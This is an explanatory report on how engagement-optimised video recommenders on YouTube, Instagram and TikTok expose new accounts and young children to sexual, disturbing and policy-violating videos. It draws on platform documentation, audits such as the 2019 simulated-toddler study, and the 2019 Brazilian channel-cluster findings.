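# How Engagement-Driven Video Recommendation Exposes New Users to Sexual and Other Policy-Violating Content

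## How a video platform chooses what to show a new user

Engagement-driven recommendation chooses videos by predicting how likely a person is to click, how long they will watch, and whether they will like the video or watch it again. YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and the Chinese short-video apps choose most of what people watch this way. Most of the recommended videos are harmless, but researchers and journalists have followed recommendations from ordinary videos and new accounts to sexual material and other videos that the platforms' published rules forbid. Such videos are policy-violating content, whether or not they are also illegal. Some recommendations lead to videos that the rules allow for adults but that the platforms say they keep from minors.

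A recommender can lead people to sexual or other policy-violating videos without anyone intending it, even when each part of the system serves a reasonable purpose. These parts matter most for a new account, meaning an account or signed-out browser with no viewing history, because the recommender has almost no information about the person, who hasn't asked for any particular kind of video.

### Two stages and a loop

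A platform cannot run its best prediction model on every video for every visitor, so it chooses videos in two stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) gave the classic description of this design. The system it described is no longer in use, but the outline has lasted. The Morning Paper's blog summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), explains the steps. The first stage, candidate generation, cut a catalogue of millions of videos to a few hundred. The model represented each video as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averaged the embeddings of everything the person had watched. It treated past searches the same way, added demographic and geographic features, and selected the videos that best fitted the result. It was trained to predict the next video a person would watch.

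The second stage, ranking, scored those few hundred videos with a separate network that used hundreds of features, and sorted them by expected watch time. The system then recorded whether the viewer clicked, watched or ignored the videos it showed. It used that history to choose what it showed next, and engineers used the logs to train the next version of the model.

Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, a public explanation last updated in November 2025, describes much the same sequence for Instagram's short videos. The system gathers possible reels, a lightweight model cuts them to about 100, heavier models predict how the person will respond to each, and a final score sets the order. Partway through, the system also removes reels that may break the rules or that Meta considers unfit to recommend.

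The first stage has changed most since 2016. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes a YouTube system built on a language model from Google's Gemini family. Each video gets a Semantic ID, a short sequence of code tokens derived from its images, sound and text. The model takes in roughly the last 100 videos a person has watched and generates the Semantic IDs of videos they are likely to watch next, from a catalogue of billions. YouTube uses it in production for long videos and for Shorts, its short-video feed. The model is still trained to predict the next watch, though the engineers now favour training examples with good engagement and satisfaction signals.

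The engineers also counted how many different videos made up 95% of everything a model recommended. The new model's count was 2.6 times the older model's for long videos and 13 times for Shorts. The engineers reasonably treat this as a gain, since it serves people with unusual tastes better. It also means that recommendations now reach much further into the obscure part of the catalogue, where fewer viewers have had the chance to report a bad video.

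### What watch time rewards

Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube rebuilt its service around watch time from 2012 to reduce "clickbait", and that critics inside and outside the company objected to the new focus. YouTube told its creators at the time that it optimised for how much a video added to a longer viewing session. In 2016, YouTube engineers similarly argued that ranking by clicks promotes deceptive videos that people abandon.

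An invented example shows what the change fixed and what it didn't. Suppose the platform shows the preview images of two videos to 1,000 people each. The click rates below fall within the 2% to 10% range that YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs* give for half of all channels and videos.

| | Sewing lesson | Provocative video |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 40 | 90 |
| Average time watched | 180 seconds | 100 seconds |
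| Total time watched | 7,200 seconds | 9,000 seconds |
| Viewers glad they watched | 36 | 27 |
| Viewers who wish they had not | 4 | 63 |

The lesson averages 7.2 seconds of watch time per showing and the provocative video 9.0, so the provocative video ranks first, even though nine in ten viewers liked the lesson and seven in ten regretted the other. The 2016 ranker estimated such figures with weighted logistic regression. Plain logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which is clicks divided by non-clicks. The weighted version counts each click once for every second watched, so the odds become 7,200/960, or 7.5, for the lesson and 9,000/910, or 9.9, for the provocative video. When clicks are rare, these odds are close to the expected watch time per showing.

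If people had left the provocative video after 20 seconds, its total watch time would have dropped to 1,800 seconds and it would have ranked lower. Ranking by watch time therefore demotes videos that mislead people into clicking, but not videos that show what they advertise and keep people watching who would rather not have seen them.

Platform engineers have worked for years on rankers that consider more than watch time. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) presented a ranker with several competing objectives. YouTube's help pages now list likes, dislikes, "Not interested" clicks and satisfaction surveys among the signals. Measures of success have also changed, but they still include watch time. In *Tokens are All You Need*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) judge changes to YouTube's models by a composite of prolonged watch time and positive actions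 such as likes and saves.

In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, YouTube Shorts engineers Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) note that a long watch can come from either enjoyment or passive consumption, and warn that optimising raw engagement can amplify such measurement errors. Their model first predicts how much of a response follows from the video's length, the session and the person's general habits. It then explains the remainder with three hidden quantities: how much the person consumed, how readily they react, and whether the reaction was positive or negative. The ranking score leaves out how readily they react and uses the other two. In live tests, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, also correct watch time for duration, popularity and individual habit in *Relative Advantage Debiasing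 for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*.

In the invented example, such a correction could work: multiplying each total by the share of viewers who were glad they watched gives the lesson a score of 6,480 against 2,700. But that share is hard to measure. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) finds that people's direct answers about whether a video satisfied them track satisfaction better than their behaviour does, but are extremely sparse.

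Users also rarely complain. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, analysed a month of 2022 viewing logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They kept only the users who had pressed "Report" or "Do not recommend" at least once, about 29% of the sample. Even among these users, more than 95% flagged fewer than one video in a hundred. About 8% of the users they kept were later shown a video they had already flagged. The share of each video watched had a similar-looking distribution for flagged videos and the rest, so a ranker that learned only from viewing time would have had little in those logs to distinguish the unwanted videos.

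Holding users' attention also makes money for a platform. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) reports a field experiment on 516,201 users of a large video platform that added a curiosity objective to the existing relevance score. Viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation. The paper estimates that the change would bring in an extra $101 million to $108 million a year if all users responded alike, and the platform has kept it. The experiment did not concern sexual videos, but it gives an idea of how much revenue a platform gives up when it reduces the weight of an attention objective.

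### An account with no history

A new user has no past watches to average, so the recommender has to rely on context. YouTube lists location, language and time of day, and its advice to creators also lists the device. The 2016 design's demographic features include age, which on a new account is usually the age the user entered at registration. TikTok (2023) asks new users to choose interests such as pets or travel, and shows those who decline a general feed of popular videos. It also considers language, country and device, but gives them less weight than anything the user does.

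When a platform knows only a new user's country, stated age and type of phone, its best prediction of the user's tastes is roughly the average for people who share those traits. If a child registers with an adult's birth date, the first recommendations are therefore based on what adults watch.

Recommendations also depend on the page. A YouTube user who has watch history turned off and little earlier history gets a homepage with a search bar and a menu but no recommendations. Beside a playing video, YouTube bases its suggestions mainly on that video, so someone who arrives from a search or a friend's link gets suggestions immediately.

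The first few videos a new user watches have a large effect on their viewing profile. Under the 2016 method, which averages a person's viewing history, the first video makes up the whole profile when it is watched, the second makes up half, and the hundredth makes up 1%. Newer models combine the history differently, but after one video they still have only that video to learn from. Li and colleagues at YouTube have tried to extract more from each video. They note that models relying on which videos people watch together generalise badly to new users, so they use a compressed description of each video's content instead. Their success measure rose by 0.28% for new users on the homepage, compared with 0.08% across the site. The new-user figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.56%. If the gain is real, a single watched video is now a better guide to what to show next than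 it used to be.

The first seconds of a video matter even more in short-video feeds. Each video starts without a click, and the only response every viewer gives is to keep watching or swipe away. Meta says its Reels system predicts the chance that a person will watch a reel for less than three seconds, based partly on how often people skipped it within two seconds of its opening. The system also predicts the chance that the person will watch more of the reel than 95% of viewers of reels of that length.

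*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, a 2025 audit, used simulated viewers to test how watch time affects recommendations on news topics about Russia and China. Some viewers skipped every video after three seconds, while others stayed longer on videos that matched an assigned interest. It reports that differences of 3 to 60 seconds produced large and lasting shifts in later recommendations, though trending videos or the time of day may account for part of the effect. A person who stops for eight seconds out of shock leaves the same record of watch time as one who stops out of interest. That misleading record has little effect on an established account with thousands of others, but it may be a tenth of the records on a new account.

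### How shared audiences link videos

Recommenders also compare viewers with one another. YouTube says its system matches a person's viewing habits with those of similar viewers and uses those matches to suggest videos. Two videos therefore become linked when the same people watch both, whatever the videos contain.

He and colleagues train their model to give similar codes to videos that share an audience. During training, the model compares each video with one that appeared near it in people's viewing histories and with the other videos in the batch. Training raises the video's similarity to the one from the viewing histories relative to the others. This step improves the model's predictions, which gives a platform a reason to keep it. When the engineers removed it, the right video appeared among the model's ten best guesses 12.6% of the time, down from 14.4%.

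Suppose a yoga lesson has 500 viewers. Two hundred of them mostly watch sexual videos and found something they liked in the lesson. The other 300 have scattered interests, such as cookery and football, and have no other video in common. The lesson's strongest link is then to sexual videos, though its uploader did nothing to cause this. If the same 200 people watched a hit song with five million viewers, they would make up only 0.004% of its audience. A small, persistent audience can therefore distort the links from an obscure video more easily than those from a popular one.

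Anyone who opens the lesson may now find sexual videos beside it. Some people click out of interest or puzzlement, and each click adds to the shared audience that produced the suggestion. When this happens across many uploaders, it creates a channel cluster, which is a group of channels that recommendations link to each other more densely than to the rest of the platform. Researchers found such clusters when they mapped YouTube channels in Brazil.

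Clusters probably also survive the removal of single videos. The codes in a Semantic ID go from general to specific, and in one of the designs that Li and colleagues use, videos whose IDs begin with the same codes share part of what the model has learned about their audiences. That lets YouTube recommend a good new video before many people have watched it. A new upload that resembles a deleted video would benefit in the same way.

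### Entering and staying

A study can start from a harmless video, called the seed video, and move from one recommended video to the next. This sequence is a recommendation chain, and each move is a step. How much a cluster matters depends on two rates. The entry rate is the chance that a recommendation shown with a harmless video is a violating one. The staying rate is the chance that a recommendation shown with a violating video is another violating one.

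In a very long chain, the share of violating videos, *v*, depends on the entry rate, *e*, and the staying rate, *s*. Moves into violating material must balance moves out of it. Moves in happen at the rate (1 − *v*) × *e* and moves out at the rate *v* × (1 − *s*), so *v* = *e* / (*e* + 1 − *s*).

The chance of meeting at least one violating video within ten steps of a harmless start is 1 − (1 − *e*)¹⁰. The staying rate does not appear in it, because it has no effect until the first violating video has turned up. With invented rates:

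| | Base case | Higher staying rate | Higher entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rate | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Staying rate | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Violating share of a long chain | 2.0% | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| Chance of at least one in ten steps | 9.6% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| Average run of violating videos, once begun | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Average number met in ten steps | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Raising the staying rate from 50% to 90% does not change how many people see a violating video, but those who do see an average of ten in a row instead of two. Doubling the entry rate produces nearly as many violating views in ten steps as the higher staying rate does, but spreads them over almost twice as many people. Breaking up clusters of violating videos therefore greatly reduces exposure for a minority of users, while keeping violating videos away from harmless ones slightly reduces it for many. If a study reports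 only the overall share of violating views, readers cannot tell which of the two problems it found.

Real chains are less regular than the example, which assumes a viewer who picks recommendations at random and a system that ignores past viewing. Those assumptions roughly match signed-out browsing. On an account with a history, watching one violating video to the end can raise both rates afterwards. Real viewers also turn back instead of continuing along a chain.

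### Illegal, forbidden, restricted, borderline

Much confusion about the scale of the problem comes from counting illegal, policy-violating and age-inappropriate content as if they were the same. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and platforms have to remove them whatever their own rules say. Pornography made by consenting adults is legal in many countries but violates the policies of YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Age-inappropriate content, which might include a film clip with an inexplicit sex scene, is allowed for adults, and platforms say they keep it from minors.

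YouTube defines borderline content as videos that come close to breaking its rules but don't. An example would be a clothed performance advertised as sex in its title and preview image. YouTube leaves such videos up but tries to recommend them less. It reported that changes made in 2019 led to a 70% drop that year in American watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels people did not subscribe to, and it set a goal of keeping such videos below 0.5% of views. Both figures cover all borderline content, so they don't show the results for sexual videos alone.

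A platform may therefore allow a video without making it eligible for recommendation. TikTok, for example, permits videos of graphic medical procedures but may keep them out of its main feed because they could shock people who had not asked to see them. When a borderline video reaches a new account, the platform may have failed to follow its stated recommendation standards without breaking any published rule about what it hosts.

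### How anyone can tell

Outsiders cannot inspect the models, and each way of studying them from outside catches part of the picture.

A crawl follows recommendation links from one video to the next. In *What's "Up Next"?* (2021), Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues collected the top 20 YouTube search results for each of three topics every day for 47 days. They then collected the first five recommendations beside each video and repeated this for three steps, which gave up to 3,100 recommendations a day for each topic (100, then 500, then 2,500). A crawl on this scale can map clusters of videos and estimate how often recommendations enter and stay within them, but it cannot show what anyone watched. The researchers also could not account for personal preferences, because the crawler sent no cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning visitor.

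Researchers run test accounts as if they belonged to ordinary users and record the videos each one receives as it builds a history. For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) registered accounts with ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, three for each combination of age and country. They routed each account's traffic through the right country because TikTok determines location from the IP address, not the region in the profile. In some sessions the accounts only scrolled through the feed, without searching, liking, following or commenting. In others they also searched for harmful topics. When two accounts differ only in registered age or country, a lasting difference between their feeds is good evidence that the age or country caused it.

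The test accounts differed from real users because their scrolling script waited only half a second to a second before moving on, which gave TikTok almost none of the lingering that shapes a real feed. Labelling the videos introduced further error. Saffari and Pierri had an AI model judge them, and the best set-up reached an agreement of 0.42 with native speakers on 300 videos, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI providers' safety filters also refused some of the most explicit videos, so the count of these is too low.

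A study's findings can depend on which part of the platform researchers examine. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) found that an account's viewing history changed its YouTube homepage far more than it changed the suggestions beside a video. The paper also contrasts its simulated users with a study by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which volunteers installed a browser extension and went on using YouTube as usual. Viewing data donated in this way shows what happened to actual users, including what they chose to click, which scripted accounts cannot show. However, researchers cannot control what volunteers do between recommendations. Volunteers are also seldom typical users, and few of them are 13 years old.

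Only the platforms can measure views across all their users. The figure they usually report is the violative view rate, an estimate of the share of all views that go to videos breaking the platform's rules. It weights each video by how often people watched it, so a violating video that nobody watched does not raise the rate. By definition, it leaves out borderline and age-inappropriate videos that do not break the rules. Because it is an average over all users, a rate of 0.1% could mean that one in every thousand videos each user watches breaks the rules, or that 99% of users see no violating videos while the other 1%, who watch no more than the rest, see one in every ten.

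## YouTube videos for young children and the recommendations that follow them

In 2017, parents and journalists drew attention to YouTube videos that looked like children's cartoons but contained violence, frightening scenes or sexual themes. Many used famous characters without permission. The BBC reported on these imitations in March, and in November the New York Times found some in YouTube Kids, the company's app for children. A few days later, in *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, the artist and writer James Bridle (2017) blamed both the people who upload the videos and the way YouTube distributes them.

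### A simulated toddler

*Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) was the first large attempt to measure how often such videos turned up. The researchers used 64 search phrases and 33 channels from a Reddit forum that warned parents about the scandal to find 1,074 seed videos. They found another 2,342 using 83 phrases from a second forum, which lists full cartoons. For comparison, they added 8,391 random seed videos and 500 that were popular in five countries. They then followed the top ten recommendations from each seed for up to three steps and gathered about 845,000 more videos.

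Two of the researchers and 76 students labelled about 5,000 videos by hand. Both researchers and one student judged each video. "Suitable" videos were harmless and of interest to children aged one to five. "Disturbing" videos targeted the same ages but contained something that would earn at least a PG rating in an American cinema. "Restricted" videos did not target toddlers and were unfit for anyone under 17, and everything else was "irrelevant". The disturbing label covers injections, screaming and children hitting each other as well as sexual hints and nudity, so the study's figures do not measure sexual content alone. Agreement among the judges was moderate, at 0.60 out of 1. The researchers dropped the 4% of videos on which all three judges disagreed, leaving 4,797.

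They used these labels to train a neural network on each video's title, tags, preview image and statistics, such as views and likes. The network chose the right label out of four only 64% of the time. They therefore merged disturbing and restricted videos into one "inappropriate" class and the rest into an "appropriate" one, which raised accuracy to 84.3%, compared with the 71.9% they would have gotten by labeling every video appropriate.

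The classifier then sorted the whole collection into two classes. The paper also counts the recommendation links between these classes, and dividing those counts by the total number of links leaving each class gives the entry and staying rates.

| Source of seeds | Videos sorted | Inappropriate | Entry rate | Staying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal-related | 233,337 | 1.05% | 0.64% | 3.3% |
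| Other children's videos | 154,957 | 0.45% | 0.26% | 4.5% |
| Random | 481,907 | 0.72% | 0.53% | 9.5% |
| Popular | 10,974 | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0% |

By this count, an inappropriate video near the scandal-related seeds was five times as likely as an appropriate one to lead to an inappropriate video. But about 97% of its recommendations were for appropriate videos, so a child who clicked at random would usually have left the inappropriate material after one video.

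The collection included only videos within three steps of its seeds, so the researchers also ran live walks through YouTube's recommendations. They removed the offensive words from the scandal-related phrases, searched YouTube for what remained, and picked one of the top ten results at random. They then followed random recommendations for ten steps, and repeated this process 100 times for each phrase. At least one inappropriate video appeared in 3.5% of these walks, compared with 1.3% of walks that started from the ordinary cartoon phrases.

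The paper presents the 3.5% as the risk to a toddler who starts with suitable videos. But it describes checking only that the search phrase was clean, not that the first video was suitable, so some of the risk may come from YouTube's search results.

### Why harmless cartoons lead to disturbing ones

A video that borrows a popular character also gets some of the recommendations for that character. Bridle describes uploaders who copy popular cartoons outright, and others who fill their titles with names and phrases common in children's videos so that their videos appear in search results, beside other videos and in autoplay. Because anyone can upload a cartoon to YouTube, a familiar character there is a less reliable guide than on television to who made the video and for what age.

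Among the hand-labelled videos, the text was little help in identifying the disturbing ones. Of the scandal-related videos with one superhero's name in the title, 82.6% were disturbing, but the name also appeared on suitable videos. About half of those tagged "cartoon" were disturbing. Uploaders had filed 36 of the 857 disturbing videos under Education or Music, where a parent might well look.

The two kinds of video also share an audience, which is enough for a recommender to link them. A three-year-old cannot read a title and is unlikely to press "Not interested". Bridle describes small children replaying videos again and again, or hitting the sidebar to get another. A frightened child who keeps watching adds watch time like any other viewer. Likes did not help identify disturbing videos either. These videos had a higher proportion of likes than suitable ones, which Papadamou and colleagues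 took as a sign of manipulation.

### From ten steps to a hundred

Ten videos is a short session for many children. To estimate the risk over longer viewing, suppose that each step has the same chance, *p*, of reaching an inappropriate video, regardless of earlier steps. The 3.5% result over ten steps then means that 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.035, so *p* is about 0.36%. Over a hundred steps, the chance of reaching at least one such video is 1 − 0.965¹⁰, or about 30%. The 1.3% result for ordinary cartoon phrases gives about 0.13% per step and 12% over a hundred steps. A child who watches five-minute cartoons for an hour a day watches a hundred in just over a week.

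The study's own results contradict the assumption that the chance of reaching an inappropriate video is the same at every step. Most of these videos appeared at the first step, and fewer appeared as the walks went on. For phrases about one preschool cartoon, 2.9% of walks included an inappropriate video, and 2.3% included one at the first step. The risk over the remaining nine steps therefore averaged only about 0.07% per step. At that rate, 9% of hundred-step walks would include an inappropriate video, compared with 25% if the chance were constant.

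Inappropriate videos cluster around certain characters and channels, which explains part of this. The risk is high near those clusters and low elsewhere, and a random walk soon drifts away from them. Between 0.5% and 3.2% of walks reached an inappropriate video, depending on the group of phrases. Such differences lower the share of children exposed over a hundred steps, because the same few children meet the videos repeatedly while others never do. In the extreme case, if a tenth of starting points accounted for all the risk behind the 3.5%, a hundred steps would expose just under 10% of children.

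Repeated viewing also lowers the figure, since a child who watches one harmless video twenty times has taken twenty steps but seen few new videos. If the child's favourite video is disturbing, however, rewatching it multiplies the exposure.

Autoplay could make the risk higher or lower than it was for the simulated toddler, which was equally likely to choose any of the recommendations. Autoplay plays the one YouTube puts first. This is safer than random clicking if YouTube usually puts an established channel first, but if a disturbing imitation is the first recommendation for a popular cartoon, every child who lets the cartoon finish will see it.

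A child's viewing history can also lead YouTube to recommend more good programmes or more videos like a bad one. The walks did not include any viewing history, and Papadamou (2021) acknowledges in the later thesis *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* that they captured only some aspects of the recommender. A child who watches a disturbing video to the end may be recommended more of them than the walks suggest, and the low staying rates in the table cannot rule that out.

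The 30% is therefore best read as an illustration of how a small risk adds up. It is not an estimate for real children.

### What the classifier missed

Classifier error probably matters more than any of these assumptions. The researchers inspected all 338 videos that the classifier had flagged during the walks and judged 84.6% of them, or about 286, disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that it had passed as appropriate and found 1.6% of those disturbing. The paper treats this as a small error, but 1.6% of 176,619 is about 2,800 videos, so the classifier may have missed about ten disturbing videos for every one it caught.

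The sample contained only about five such videos, so the true share could be between 0.5% and 4%. Even at 0.5%, the classifier would have missed three for each one it caught. If missed videos made up 1.6% of the videos in the walks and were spread evenly, the chance of meeting one within ten steps would be about 15%, but they may have been concentrated in a few walks.

The hand labels support the same conclusion. Judges labeled 47 of 961 videos (4.9%) from the ordinary cartoon searches as disturbing, while the classifier flagged only 0.45% of the larger collection that grew from those searches. That collection includes many videos further from the seeds, which could account for some of the gap.

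One likely reason is that the classifier did not analyze the videos themselves. It relied almost entirely on the preview image, which alone gave 63.6% accuracy on the four labels, compared with 64.0% for all the inputs together. Disturbing videos often had innocent preview images. Papadamou reports that adding 45 frames from each video lowered accuracy and required more than 50 times the resources for training.

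Videos the classifier missed would also make the staying rates too low. When two disturbing videos appear in each other's recommendations and the classifier misses one, the study counts the link to the missed video as an escape. The study therefore gives good evidence that ordinary children's searches could lead to disturbing videos within a few clicks, but weak evidence about how tightly those videos were linked.

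The study is also old, and nobody can repeat it in the same way. It found related videos through a function of YouTube's interface for researchers that YouTube withdrew in 2023, according to *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That* (Efstratiou, 2025). The seed videos would also be hard to collect again. When Efstratiou sent identical searches through the interface for 12 weeks, for some topics fewer than half the videos in the first set of results were still in the last.

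### What YouTube changed

In November 2017, while the scandal was still in the news, YouTube announced in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* (Wright, 2017) that it had closed more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos that could endanger children. It had also begun to let only signed-in adults watch videos that put family characters in mature scenes. Since June, it had removed ads from 3.5 million videos that showed such characters behaving violently or offensively. Removing ads takes away much of the reason to make these videos, but does not by itself stop the recommender from suggesting them.

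In May 2019, Papadamou and colleagues checked which of their labelled videos were still online. About 20.5% of the disturbing videos were gone, but so were 9.7% of the suitable ones, which YouTube had no obvious safety reason to remove. Of the disturbing videos still online, YouTube had age-restricted 6.9%. The disturbing videos were on average 942 days old, so YouTube had had time to find them. A follow-up, *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022), looked at the channels in mid-2021. Only about 5% of the channels with reported disturbing videos had no public videos left, though the other channels may have deleted their disturbing videos.

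By 2021, YouTube had extended its child safety policy to videos that target young children and contain sexual themes, violence or other mature material, so much of what Papadamou and colleagues called disturbing now violates policy. YouTube also wrote quality principles with child development specialists, which it uses to promote good children's videos in recommendations, demote poor ones and decide what enters YouTube Kids. YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content* lists confusing mass-produced videos, titles stuffed with popular keywords and the strange use of children's characters as signs of low quality. Channels that mostly post such videos may lose their share of advertising revenue.

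In *Giving kids and teens a safer experience online*, Google announced that YouTube would turn autoplay off for users under 18 and that autoplay would be off by default on YouTube Kids. A toddler who watches on a parent's account would not get that protection automatically, because YouTube would treat the viewer as an adult.

### Machine-made videos

Recent investigations have focused on videos made cheaply with generative AI. The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. The investigation, carried by The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026), found that the recommender was pushing bizarre and often nonsensical AI videos from channels that claimed to teach toddlers. In one video, a horse with two arms and four legs hatched from an egg.

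The New York Times watched popular children's channels and then recorded the Shorts that YouTube recommended. More than 40% appeared to contain AI-generated images, according to a summary in techyes' *YouTube's algorithm loves feeding AI slop to kids*. Particle.news' *YouTube Penalizes Channels After NYT Finds Algorithm Flooding Kids' Feeds* reports that the share exceeded 40% only in some sessions, so the figure may not be an average. Fortune (2026) reports that the newspaper also found such videos throughout YouTube Kids, where selection is stricter.

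The 40% figure shows at most that mass-produced videos can quickly fill a young child's feed under the current recommender. It does not suggest that the risk Papadamou and colleagues measured has risen from 3.5% to 40%. A video of a horse with arms, for example, may teach a child nothing, but it is not sexual or frightening as the 2019 labels define those terms. After the Times investigation, YouTube removed individual videos that broke its child safety rules and cut off revenue to five channels.

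They can do so partly because each video costs so little to make. 张 (2026), in *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, cites an account examined by El País that had posted more than 4,000 road-safety cartoons since opening in April 2025, about ten a day. Some accounts test different characters and thumbnails and keep the combinations that get the most views. In 2017, Bridle described people doing similar work with stock animation and keyword lists. 张 also cites research by the video company Kapwing, which found that low-quality AI videos made up about 20% of what YouTube first showed a new user. Many were clearly for children.

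Some AI-generated videos resemble those of 2017. Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies in kids* (2026) reports on a study describing a surge of repetitive and sometimes violent AI videos for children on TikTok and YouTube. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) builds a test set from videos on real platforms and uses 26 labels, in six groups, to cover the risks. Its review system gathers evidence over several rounds of questions before assigning a label, so it may handle videos with misleading titles and preview images better than the 2019 classifier did.

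YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named low-quality AI video as a top priority for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). In April, more than 200 organisations and experts signed a letter, organised by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asking the company to do more. Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers among the signatories. YouTube has since clarified which videos can earn money, as The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) reports. But it does not require labels on animated AI videos for children, so parents have to spot them themselves.

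There is less evidence from actual families. The research review *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) cites parents whose smart-home screens had shown violent videos with familiar children's characters, and who had little control over what appeared. At a Brookings (2026) event, a researcher described a lab that asks parents of toddlers for links to the YouTube videos their children have watched, then rates each video for quality. The lab began finding nonsensical AI videos among them a year or two before the event. Its method avoids the main weaknesses of the simulated toddler because real children choose the videos and people watch them before rating them.

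## The channel clusters found on YouTube in Brazil

In 2019, Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that YouTube's recommendations were leading people who watched sexual videos to videos of children, many of them innocent home movies. They came across this while mapping political and popular channels on Brazilian YouTube, as Kaiser and Rauchfleisch had already done for the United States and Germany. The New York Times reported the discovery in early June 2019, and *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* (Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, 2019) described the method a few weeks later.

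### Five rounds of channel recommendations

At the time, a YouTube channel's page could show two lists of other channels. The owner picked the "featured" channels, and YouTube's recommender generated the "related" ones. The researchers began with 451 channels: political channels, conspiracy-theory channels and the top 250 on Social Blade, a site that ranks channels by their statistics. Adding the channels that those owners featured raised the number to 1,851. The researchers then collected the related channels of all 1,851, the related channels of any new ones, and so on for five rounds, which produced a network of 12,341 channels.

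The researchers looked closely at perhaps 3,000 channels in the four largest groups in this network. They found about 50 sexually suggestive channels, or 0.4% of the network. Some showed adults and some showed minors.

The researchers took these channels' most-viewed videos since January 2018 and collected the top 20 recommendations for each. They counted a recommendation from one channel's video to another channel's video as a link between the two channels. These links formed a second network, which the researchers divided into groups using community detection.

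### What community detection does

Community detection automatically finds densely linked groups, such as channel clusters. It uses only the list of links, with no information on the channels' topics.

Kaiser and Rauchfleisch do not name their community detection algorithm, but they analysed the first network in the program Gephi, which uses the Louvain algorithm, according to *Community as a Vague Operator* (2022). Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues introduced this algorithm at the University of Louvain in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008). It rates each way of dividing a network by its modularity, the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected there if every channel kept its number of links but the links led to random channels. A group with *L* internal links contributes *L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)², where *m* is the number of links in the whole network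 and *d* is the sum of the link counts of the group's channels.

In an invented example, four channels are about football and four are about cookery. Each is linked to the other three on its subject, and one more link joins the two subjects. If the software groups the channels by subject, 12 of the 13 links fall inside a group. Half would be expected to do so by chance, so the modularity is 12/13 − 1/2, or 0.42. Putting all eight channels in one group scores zero, because every link would then fall inside the group by chance too. Software that looks for the highest score will therefore separate football from cookery using only the links between channels.

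A large network can be divided in too many ways for a computer to check them all, so the Louvain algorithm checks only some of them. It starts with each channel in its own group and moves channels into their neighbours' groups as long as this raises the score. Then it treats each group as a single channel and repeats the process.

Blondel and colleagues tested the algorithm on six months of phone calls among 2.6 million Belgian customers. In all but one of the 36 groups with more than 10,000 members, over 85% of the people spoke the same language, though the algorithm used only data on who had called whom. In the same way, it can group sexualised videos together without any information about what they show.

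Someone still has to examine the channels in each group, because the algorithm will divide even a network of random links into groups, and it doesn't show why the channels in a group belong together.

### Three groups of channels

The first group the researchers identified showed people who appeared to be adults in suggestive but not explicit situations, and some of these videos carried advertising. In the second group, one channel belonged to an adult who used YouTube to direct viewers to other sites, presumably to earn money, while others seemed to belong to teenagers. Most channels in the third group showed small children, lightly dressed. Some of these channels seemed to belong to a parent or to the child, and others had uploaded videos of many children.

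Kaiser and Rauchfleisch watched only a few of the videos. They thought most or all of those were legal in the United States, but that some certainly broke YouTube's terms of service. On channels that seemed to belong to families, the videos they checked typically had three or four views. One had more than 250,000, and the difference they noticed was that the child in it wore less clothing. The New York Times article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, describes a home video by a 10-year-old near Rio de Janeiro that reached 400,000 views.

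Those numbers show that strangers were finding the videos, but not how they found them. News outlets had already reported that people with a sexual interest in children were using YouTube's comments to guide one another, so some viewers may have found the videos that way. Only a channel's owner can see how much of its traffic comes from recommendations, as Kaiser and Rauchfleisch point out in Brookings' *How YouTube helps form homogeneous online communities*.

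### How a home movie joins the cluster

Shared audiences can explain how family videos came to be linked to sexual ones. If twenty people who mostly watch sexual videos come across a home movie with four views, they become most of its audience. The recommender can then link the two kinds of video without a rule about sex or age, and without detecting that the home movie shows a child.

Overlapping audiences can also produce a gradual progression. Suppose many viewers of one video also watch a second, and many viewers of the second also watch a third. Even if hardly anyone watches both the first and the third, a person can get from one to the other in two clicks.

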